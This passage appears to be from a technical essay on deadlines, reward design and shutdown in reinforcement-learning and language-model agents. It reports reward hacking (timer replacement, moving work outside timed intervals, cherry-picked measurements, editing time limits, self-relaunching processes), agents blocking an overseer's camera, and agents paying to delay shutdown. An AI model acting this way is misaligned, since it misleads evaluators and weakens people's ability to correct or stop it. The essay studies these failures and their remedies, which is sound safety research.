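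| 6 steps | 62.0% |
| 7 steps or more | 100% |

With seven steps, the agent can stay on the safe path all the way. Discounting does not account for the number of steps available. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy leaves the path after two steps, and with γ = 0.6 it walks onto the ice immediately, even if the deadline would have allowed a guaranteed rescue.

In the hardest task, the agent had to collect three ropes in order and reach the friend within 15 steps. Ordinary Q-learning needed about 500,000 moves to learn a policy that earned any reward. QTRM-learning needed the fewest moves of the four algorithms compared. However, each of its moves required 60 updates, one for each pairing of 4 machine states with 15 step numbers, so its advantage was much less clear when Braun counted updates instead.

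### As soon as possible, or in time

In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues examine whether an agent trained to finish as fast as possible will also meet its deadlines. They call a policy deadline-safe if it reaches its target by the deadline from every allowed starting point. They prove that if any deadline-safe policy exists, the fastest policy is also deadline-safe. Their definitions assume that an action always has the same result.

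With randomness, the fastest policy on average can miss the deadline more often. Suppose the office agent has until step 10 to file its report and can use either of two portals:

| Portal | When the report arrives | Average | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Step 3 with probability 0.8, otherwise step 20 | 6.4 | 20% |
| Slow | Always step 9 | 9 | 0% |

An agent that pays 1 for every step until the report arrives will choose the fast portal and miss one deadline in five.

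Liu and colleagues remove the bonus for speed. Before the agent reaches its target, it receives small penalties that depend on its distance, because it would otherwise have little to learn from. Once it arrives, the reward function pays the penalties back over the remaining steps. Every on-time run then totals 10 and every failed run −10. If P is the probability of success, the expected total without discounting is

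10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10,

so maximising the reward is the same as maximising P. The price is a larger state, which has to include the remaining time, the history of rewards and whether the agent has already arrived.

They compared this reward with two others on a simulated electric motor and a simulated rotating body, such as a satellite. One alternative used robustness scores from signal temporal logic and favoured speed. The other depended only on distances to the target and the obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that reached the target on time without entering an unsafe region:

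| System and deadline | Equal reward for on-time runs | Signal temporal logic | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 15 steps | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| Motor, 20 steps | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| Motor, 30 steps | 100% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Rotating body, 15 steps | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Rotating body, 20 steps | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| Rotating body, 30 steps | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The new reward did best throughout, especially with short deadlines, but it's not obvious that this is because speed and punctuality conflict. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, a perfectly trained fast agent would meet every deadline that any policy could guarantee. The difference probably has more to do with how easily the agents learned from each reward, and perhaps with the extra information about time in the first agent's state. An experiment with random delays, like those of the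 two portals, would be a better test of whether speed and punctuality conflict.

### How agents can game the horizon

An agent can game the horizon by being negligent near the end of an episode, by ending the episode early to escape penalties, or by stalling so that no failure is ever recorded. The evidence is stronger for some of these behaviors than for others.

Neglect is the best-documented failure. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper 300 steps to travel as far as possible, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. This is a good strategy for a 300-step race, and it is a failure only if the designer wanted a robot that can keep going.

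A designer who wants the robot to stay upright after the finish can require G[0,300+k] upright, so that a fall within k steps after step 300 violates the specification. An equivalent reward machine would enter a waiting state after step 300 and give the reward for distance only if the robot is still upright k steps later. This adds k simulated steps to each episode, and the learner has to track a longer step count. It also detects neglect only if the effects appear within k steps. For the leaking pump, scoring four more steps in which the agent makes no decisions would be enough to make every repair worthwhile. If each repair saved 0.03 per step instead of 0.3, 34 extra steps would be needed.

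Ending the episode at random also removes the neglect. If each step has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a repair brings an average of nine more steps of savings, worth 2.7, whenever the leak occurs. However, this method works only if the agent cannot predict when the episode will end, and it does not suit a report that is due at a fixed time.

Neither Pardo and colleagues nor Braun reports an agent that learned to end an episode early, so the evidence for this behavior is a calculation. Suppose an agent on the frozen lake loses 0.2 per step and earns 1 for reaching the friend, who is seven safe steps away. A trap is one step away. The rescue gives a return of 1 − 7 × 0.2 = −0.4. If falling into the trap ends the episode, the return is −0.2, so the agent gets a higher return by jumping in.

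Braun's calculations show that the same step penalty can make a trap attractive if the episode ends there and strongly aversive if it continues. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.999, a trap where the agent keeps incurring the penalty forever has a value of about −100, so the agent avoids the traps and most of the ice near them.

One fix is to add G ¬trap to the formula and have the reward machine apply the penalties for all remaining steps when the agent enters the trap. Braun points out that putting such endings in the formula adds a machine state, which QTRM-learning then has to update after every move. In the three-rope task, this would raise the number of updates per move from 60 to 75. The designer also has to list every way a run can end, because a crash that isn't on the list still lets the agent avoid the remaining penalties. Rewarding only on-time success avoids the problem,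 since there are no penalties to escape, but the agent then gets no guidance until it first succeeds.

Stalling also appeared in Hopper. The robot earns a small bonus for every step it stays up, and with γ = 1, agents that didn't know the remaining time learned to stand still and collect it. No rule forbade this, and moving would have risked a fall, which ends the episode. This is not a pure case of horizon gaming, because the robot would keep earning the bonus in a longer episode. The cart that drifts slowly towards the edge of its track is a purer case, because it would reach the edge if the episode were longer.

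The Hopper specification lacks a requirement that the robot make progress. The formula G F[0,k] advanced, where "advanced" means that the robot has just passed a new distance marker, is violated if the robot stands still for more than k steps. The reward machine has to count the steps since the last marker, and if k is small, a robot will be penalized for pausing to regain its balance.

The reward for running out of time also affects whether an agent should act or wait. Nodari's (2023) master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, tests agents in a game called Symbol World, where the reward is 1 for choosing the right symbol, −1 for choosing the wrong one, and 0 for running out of time. Without discounting, an agent with less than an even chance of being right does better to wait for the time limit. A reward of −1 for running out of time would remove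 the incentive to wait, but then an agent that has no idea of the answer might as well guess. The agent would also need to know the remaining time, because the limit would now be part of the task.

### False labels

The agents discussed so far received correct labels. Nodari's thesis is, to its author's knowledge, the first study of attacks on agents that use reward machines, and it focuses on the labelling function. If a false label moves the machine to the wrong state, the agent pursues the wrong part of its task. For example, in a game where pressing a button makes a cookie appear, if the machine wrongly registers a press, the agent can go looking for a cookie that doesn't exist.

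Nodari trained agents with correct labels in three grid worlds and then tested each for 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. Without interference, every agent in the tests succeeded every time. Cookie World is the button game. In Keys World, the agent has to find two keys and open two doors. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction and then goes to the matching symbol. During the attack, each output of the labelling function had a fixed chance of containing random false labels:

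| Chance of false labels at each step | Failures in Cookie World | Failures in Keys World | Failures in Symbol World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 80.9% | 7.1% |

Most false labels did no harm. A successful run in Cookie World takes about 36 steps, so at the 1% level roughly 30% of runs that long would contain at least one false label, yet fewer than 2% failed. A false label matters only if the machine has a transition for it in its current state. Symbol World's low figures fit this explanation, because once the machine has registered an instruction, later errors can't change it. When agents failed in Symbol World, it was always by going to a wrong symbol, not by running out of time, so they didn't take advantage of the reward for stalling.

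The Keys World column comes from a single agent. Most of the others had learned to push against a wall in the hallway and wait for a random move to free them. That worked during training, when the agents sometimes moved at random, but their success rate fell to about 30% in tests, and Nodari discarded them. Agents trained with extra rewards for partial progress didn't have this problem. They failed 79.2% of the time at the 50% level, so the single agent's result is probably not a fluke.

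The machine for the report deadline would be more fragile in one respect, because it gives the full reward and stops as soon as it receives the label "filed". If that label is wrongly set to true with probability 0.01 at each of the 10 steps, an agent that does nothing receives the full reward in 9.6% of runs.

In Nodari's experiments, external attacks introduced the false labels after training had finished, so the agents neither caused them nor could learn from them. The failure rates therefore measure how well a trained policy performs when given false labels, and can't show whether an agent would learn to produce false labels that increase its reward. The attacks also did not change the step count, so they don't test clock tampering.

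Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine itself during training, using unreliable sensors. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming it knows the current one. The team tested Prob-IRM on three errand tasks on a grid and three tasks with moving balls, setting the accuracy of one or more sensors to 100%, 90% or 80%. Prob-IRM mostly did about as well as agents with a correct, handwritten machine. An earlier method that treated its labels as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

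Agents with 80% accurate sensors learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues explain that learning a correct machine requires some successful runs without sensor errors, and these become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If every visit needs one correct reading, about half of three-place runs and a third of five-place runs are free of errors.

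Noise can also end an episode early. Prob-IRM stops a run when the agent is at least 50% confident that the machine has reached a final state. With several noisy sensors, the small chances of wrongly detecting a final state add up over the run. In one test, this made the agent do worse with the handwritten machine than with the learned one, where its confidence happened to build more slowly.

A related weakness, which comes closer to letting an agent influence its own labels, is that the method treats each sensor reading as new evidence even if the agent hasn't moved. In one worked example, an agent that is 65% confident it has picked up coffee walks into a wall twice, gets the same reading each time, and becomes 96% confident. Part of the training reward is the rise in the agent's confidence that the whole task is complete, so an agent could in principle earn reward by standing wherever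 a faulty sensor keeps reporting success. Parac and colleagues found that the double counting had little practical effect in their experiments.

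## Effects that outlast the deadline

The email that the office agent schedules at step 8 goes out at step 50, long after the agent has switched off, so a rule about when the agent may act does not cover the sending.

Logics for finite runs ignore everything after the last step, so the designer first has to extend the record and the formula. If "ended" is true from step 11 onwards, the obvious rule is

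G(ended → ¬agent_process),

which means that no process belonging to the agent runs after the end. This catches a background job on the agent's own machine. It misses the email, because the process that sends it belongs to the mail server.

The designer could add G(ended → ¬agent_email), where agent_email is true whenever a message goes out from the agent's address. That catches the scheduled email but not one that the agent asked a colleague to send. If the agent also changed a shared password at step 8, no label records that a client can't log in at step 50. Each new label covers one more kind of effect, which the designer has to think of in advance. The monitor also has to keep running for as long as the effects might take to appear.

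### Comparing two runs

A designer might avoid listing effects one by one by requiring that the clients be no more affected than if the agent had never run. This requirement compares the actual run with one that didn't happen. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. In their sense, a property is a set of runs, so each run either has it or lacks it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and it applies to the set of all the system's possible runs.

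The best-known example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in the 1980s for computer security. It requires that the commands of users with secret access not affect what other users see. In the office example, the agent takes the place of the users with secret access, and the clients' inboxes after step 10 are what the other users see.

No LTL formula can state this requirement or guarantee a clear way to the stop button, because each formula is evaluated on one run at a time. Suppose the clients in one office get an email at step 50 whether or not the agent runs, and those in another never get one. The agent makes no difference in either office, so a correct formula would be true of every run of both. In a third office, the email goes out at step 50 if and only if the agent runs. Each of this office's two runs also occurs in one of the first two offices, so the third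 office satisfies the formula too, even though its email depends on the agent.

HyperLTL, a later extension of LTL, solves this by letting a formula refer to several runs at once:

∀π ∀π′: G(events_π = events_π′) → G(ended → inbox_π = inbox_π′)

Here "events" means everything the agent can't influence, such as incoming mail and network failures. If two runs have the same events, their inboxes must be identical after the end, whatever the agent did in either run.

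In a simulator, a designer can check this rule by running two copies with the same random numbers, one with the agent and one without. In a real office, only one of those runs takes place, so nobody has a record of what the inboxes would have held without the agent. A monitor therefore can't check the rule from its log, however long the log is.

The rule is also too strict for most work. If the agent emails its report to a client who opens it at step 30, the inboxes differ. The designer can exempt the report, but then has to decide whether to exempt its consequences too. If a colleague reads the report and decides to email every client, it is not obvious whether that email should count.

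### Putting a price on delayed effects

A softer approach makes the agent pay for the difference between acting and not acting. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which replaces the task's reward R with

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still pursue some other goal, and the goals can be random. An action receives a large penalty if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve, for better or worse.

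Comparing single steps underestimates delayed effects. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for this goal is therefore only 1 before scaling. With γ = 0.996, however, the difference in value between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

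Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps ahead. They compare what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing throughout. In their gridworld test with an off-switch, the planning agent that used this comparison left the switch alone. A version that compared only single steps disabled the switch, except when λ was so high that the agent would not complete ordinary tasks either.

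The simulation has to run far enough ahead. The one in the paper ran to step 9, but the email goes out at step 50. If the agent could still cancel the job at step 9, scheduling it might hardly change the Q-values, and the penalty would be small.

### Removing the reward for later effects

A designer can also try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from what happens after the deadline. The cut-off that makes agents neglect a leaking pump near the end of an episode also removes the reward for plans whose benefits come after the episode ends.

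*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent based on this idea. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room and gives the agent rewards. The agent maximises its reward for the current episode only, which ends when the door opens. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside, but the episode would already be over and could bring no more reward, so the agent has no reason to seek power over the outside world.

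Even if the room is securely locked, the agent could learn a wrong model of where rewards come from, in which events outside the room affect the current episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the agent favour models that need little memory, assuming that it takes more memory to simulate the outside world as well as the room than to simulate the room alone. They also assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so the agent could still behave badly in early episodes.

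Even if all of this holds, the agent has no rule against outside effects. For example, an operator may leave the room with bad advice that the agent gave for some other reason.

### When training looks past the episode

The boxed agent has the intended incentives only if nothing outside the episode affects how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that ordinary training methods can easily break this condition. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Scoring each episode separately is supposed to hide the incentive to influence later ones.

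Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The learners used a discount factor of 0, which in effect made each step its own episode, so they should defect because only the present step matters to them. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up reward now to influence a later episode.

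Each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The learners were trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and they almost always passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it compares their rewards on the latest step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated when the population was large and T was small.

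The outer loop favoured learners that cooperated, even though no individual update rewarded cooperation. A learner that had cooperated at the previous step received 1 more on the step that the outer loop measured, so it was more likely to survive and be copied.

This happened even with T = 1, when the outer loop looked at one step at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was picking up a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, and so has a higher reward. To separate this from the effect of a longer time-scale, they tried two other set-ups:

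- With REINFORCE as the outer loop, maximising the total reward over the last T steps, learners cooperated only when T was above 1.
- With Q-learning, a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, 10 of 30 learners cooperated most of the time. In three of the first five runs, they did so on about 80% to 90% of steps.

The Q-learning result depended on starting the agents in the state "cooperated" and giving them one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. Without these, the agents always learned to defect. But once the failures occurred, they persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

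A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the most accurate prediction was 0 for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners did not exploit this under ordinary training, but under population-based training they gave up accuracy at the current step to make later predictions easier.

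The team also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in similar ones, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommender every 10 steps. Over 20 trials, the outer loop produced accurate predictions sooner, partly by making users easier to predict. But users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, there was less change with the outer loop than without it.

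Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real news site. It does show that changing the training method can bring out behaviour that the reward function was never meant to encourage.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in both simple tests, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. In the Q-learning test, no learner cooperated most of the time. Swapping did not work for the recommenders, whose copies of the environment became so different that each needed different predictions.

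A company could create the same problem without any unusual algorithm. Suppose it runs twenty copies of the report-writing agent, scores each day separately, and at the end of each month replaces the worst copies with duplicates of the best. A copy that happened to persuade clients early in the month to accept shorter reports has easier work afterward. The company is therefore more likely to keep that copy, although no day's score rewarded the persuasion.

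### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

An agent that learns only from the current step may be safe but not very useful, since most tasks require some preparation. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a compromise called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). An overseer scores each action by how promising it seems for the future. The agent learns from that score and any immediate reward, but a reward from a later step never reinforces earlier actions. The agent can therefore learn to prepare if the overseer approves of the preparation, but it gets no credit for a plan merely because the plan worked.

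Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a coding task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In a loan task, the model summarised an application and then decided on it. Ordinary training taught it to hide in the summary information that it was not supposed to use. In a gridworld, an agent pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched, and the episode was meant to end after one box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera so that it could deliver more. MONA prevented all three strategies without the overseer having to detect them.

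The gridworld resembles a deadline problem because blocking the camera postpones the end of the episode. Blocking the camera increases the reward only through later boxes, so the MONA agent never received credit for doing it.

The drawback is that the agent can't discover good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. If an odd-looking first step would make a report much better, an agent in ordinary training might find it by trial and error, while an agent trained with MONA would learn it only if the overseer saw its value beforehand. MONA also has the problem that Krueger and colleagues found. A company that trains many agents with MONA and keeps those with the best long-run results is again rewarding effects across steps.

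### The incentive to move the deadline

Confining the score to an episode doesn't help if the agent can lengthen the episode. An agent that scores more in 20 steps than in 10 has a reason to delay its shutdown. But an agent made to prefer shutdown will seek to shut down immediately if it can, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes about one earlier design.

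In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer one 10-step run to another, but has no preference between a 10-step run and a 20-step run. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

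Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies that an agent will not accept worse results to change when it shuts down. Suppose the same shutdown times are possible under two options. If one option gives better results for at least one of those times and worse results for none, the agent chooses it, even if the other makes a late shutdown more likely.

An example from *Towards shutdownable agents*, an October 2026 update of work by Thornley and five colleagues, shows what this rules out. An agent is writing a legal brief and can spend some of its time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely:

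| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script costs it 2 points whenever shutdown comes.

### Training for neutrality

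To produce such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a round of this length.

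Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer rounds. If the agent can collect 2 in a short round and 4 in a long one, taking everything gives a factor of 1 in both. The power of λ then discourages repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long round four times in a row has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses long again, and by about 1.23 if it switches. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5. Thornley's group proved in an earlier paper that every policy that maximises this reward chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible within each.

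The team trained agents on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid has coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it ended up with. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. The agents used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

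| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected DReST to increase usefulness. The agents with ordinary rewards did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on the new ones, so the team suspects that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

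They also trained language models. An early experiment with a small model gave almost perfect neutrality, but the team later found that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of its language-model results. For the October update, they repeated the work with four larger models and shuffled options. The models trained on 2,048 questions about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver, then answered questions like the one about the legal brief, which were of a kind they had not trained on. In a second test, paying to influence shutdown raised the expected score only slightly. The table gives the share of answers that paid:

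| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved all four models in the intended direction, but in about two-thirds or more of its answers on the main test, each model still gave something up to influence its shutdown, which a neutral model would never do.

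DReST could have caused some of the drop by making the models' answers more random in general. But random answers would push the shares towards 50%, and two models fell below that on the small-gain test. When influencing shutdown also lowered the expected score, the DReST models did it in only 3% to 8% of answers, close to the 2% to 6% for models with ordinary rewards. This suggests that most of the change is specific to shutdown. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and none was at any risk of shutting down.

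An agent that is neutral about how long its episode lasts can also miss its deadline. If extending the episode has no downside, a perfectly neutral gridworld agent presses the delay button half the time. An office agent that used an "extend" button the same way would break the rule that it must be off by step 11 in about half its runs. A designer who relies on neutrality to protect a deadline has to make sure that every extension has some downside for the agent.

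### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this approach imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. The measure of usefulness does not show this loss because it compares the agent only with other policies that have the same amount of time. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short round, or press the button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 100. A neutral agent collects 51 on average but still has the maximum usefulness of 1. Raising the 100 increases the loss without limit, although with two round lengths the loss never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

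Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off evading tax whether or not they go to jail for it. That person ignores that evading tax makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. Thorstad also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown rests on assumptions that need more support, so accepting the drawbacks of neutrality may bring little benefit.

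Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley had already offered a partial answer, that a neutral agent should behave like someone certain they can't affect when they will die. Such a person can still work hard and plan for both a short life and a long one. The team has not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

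Thornley's answer limits the loss in expected score but doesn't remove it. In the legal brief example, neutrality lowers the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, and the training is meant to make the agent give up that 0.4. For an agent with a deadline, the loss seems acceptable when someone is available to extend the deadline, because the agent can then use the extra steps. It is harder to accept if the agent works unattended and a short delay would save the whole task.

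POST concerns how long the agent itself runs, which leaves a more serious gap for influence after the deadline. In a reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the team concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. If a helper improved the results for every possible shutdown time, a neutral agent would create it. The team adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not spend resources hiding them to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice them. Scheduling the email to the clients does not require a helper. If scheduling it at step 8 improves the agent's score for every possible shutdown time, a perfectly neutral agent will do so and then switch off without resistance.

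## What language-model agents do with timers, time limits and stop requests

The behaviour of the agents in this section is evidence about the clocks and labels that a specification depends on, because many of these agents had access to the software that did the measuring. It neither supports nor undermines the logic itself, because there is no public evidence that anyone trained the agents on a temporal-logic specification or checked them against one.

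### Changing the clock

Timers matter most in tasks where the score is a running time. In a typical task, an agent must write a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip (GPU), that runs as fast as possible. The agent's goal is to make F[0,k] done true for the smallest k it can.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled a timed programming task. The main processor hands work to a GPU and carries on, so a timer has to wait for the GPU to finish before it takes its final reading. The program o3 wrote disabled this wait and returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated, instead of calculating one. It appeared to run almost infinitely fast and gave the right result.

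METR calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or at least 30% of runs. This is possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. In another test, METR told o3 that its work would help scientists with real research, and o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

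All three figures are for reward hacking in general, with no separate count of timer tampering. The HCAST and RE-Bench rates are for an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released, and METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models do. On rare occasions, though, people have failed to start their clocks on time, so humans who run their own timers can also get them wrong.

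*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, gives separate rates for different methods. Its checks rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions:

| What the agent's program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved answers during the correctness check and reused them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
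| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| All detected exploits, including rarer ones | 589 | 14.5% |

Only the programs in the first row changed the clock. A timed specification assumes that the clock's reading equals the time that has passed, and these programs made the timing functions return less time than had passed. Roy and colleagues' timed reward machines satisfy this assumption by construction, but the benchmark needed a check for violations.

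Another remedy is to keep the program from accessing the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer in a separate process, and *CANN Bench* (2026) requires the evaluator to control everything involved in the measurement.

### Changing what is timed

Even an accurate clock gives a misleading time if some of the work happens outside the timed period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. Anthropic had not seen this hack before in these tests. It excluded the affected runs from the final scores, and people checked every run that achieved a top score.

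Here the clock was accurate, but the start and stop labels did not enclose the whole task. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds and an agent does 9 seconds of the work before the start label. The timer correctly reads 1 second, so F[0,2] done is true of the timed interval, although the user waits 10 seconds. o3's kernel is a similar case, since the timer was accurate but took its final reading too early.

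Moving work out of the timed interval is sometimes legitimate. For example, a website that prepares its pages overnight responds faster in the morning. Whether an agent has gamed the timer depends on what the designer wanted to measure, such as the user's waiting time or the total computation. The specification must therefore state which event starts the clock. To measure total computation, the interval must begin before any of the agent's code runs and end after all its processes have finished. The interval in *RealisticTritonBench* covers work by any process the kernel starts.

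An agent can also leave the timer alone and satisfy the "done" condition without completing the task. On GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects, about 30% of recent models' attempts were reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the tests for correct output. Some of the resulting programs handled only the cases in the tests, and others ran faster because the model had deleted a feature.

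### Choosing a favourable reading

Anthropic's system card also describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. Its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it labeled a reading of 7.473 microseconds, about two standard deviations lower, a "NEW BEST".

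That reading is unsurprising after so many attempts. If the noise is normally distributed, about 2.3% of readings fall at least two standard deviations below the average, so the chance of at least one in 100 reruns is 90%.

The assumption that failed was about which runs count. A designer who specifies F[0,k] done wants it to hold on every run, or at least with high probability, but reporting the best run shows only that it held once. A better-protected timer would not have helped, because the model did not change the clock or move any work. The designer can instead prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and having separate software record them all.

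Anthropic chose this one session from internal reports to illustrate the model's weaknesses as a researcher, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. The model's notes also openly described the reruns as "same code, lucky measurement", so anyone who read them would have known that the record came from luck rather than a change in the code.

### Editing a time limit

A deadline also depends on the number in the rule. Suppose the rule is F[0,k] done, and k is a setting in a file that the agent may edit. An agent that needs more time can raise k whenever it is about to run out. Even if the clock is accurate, the rule in effect becomes F done, which has no deadline.

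The best-known example is from 2024, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that describes the system, reports that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until someone stopped it by hand. The paper describes the system's sandboxing as minimal, meaning that little separated its code from the rest of the computer.

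Sakana AI's announcement described this as the system modifying "its own execution script", which suggests that it had tampered with the software that controlled it. Critics argue that the limit may have been an ordinary line in the experiment's code. The system's job was to edit that code, and the prompts that Sakana AI later released contain no mention of the time limit and no instruction to leave it alone. In the released version, the limit is in a separate program that runs the experiments, but the published screenshot seems to show an older version in which the limit was part of the experiment. If so, the system changed a setting in a file that it had permission to change.

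The objection is a good reason not to treat the incident as an escape attempt. It matters less for the deadline, because a limit doesn't bind an agent that can edit it, whatever the agent understands about the limit. The critics' account also makes the designer's mistake clearer, since nobody had marked which numbers were part of the task and which were constraints on it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the incident in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, and keep the description of the system modifying its own execution scripts. Two members of the group helped create the system. The collection is more careful with a famous story about GPT-4 persuading a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It explains that researchers had suggested hiring someone and carried out the model's actions on the website, context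 that people often omit when they retell an anecdote.

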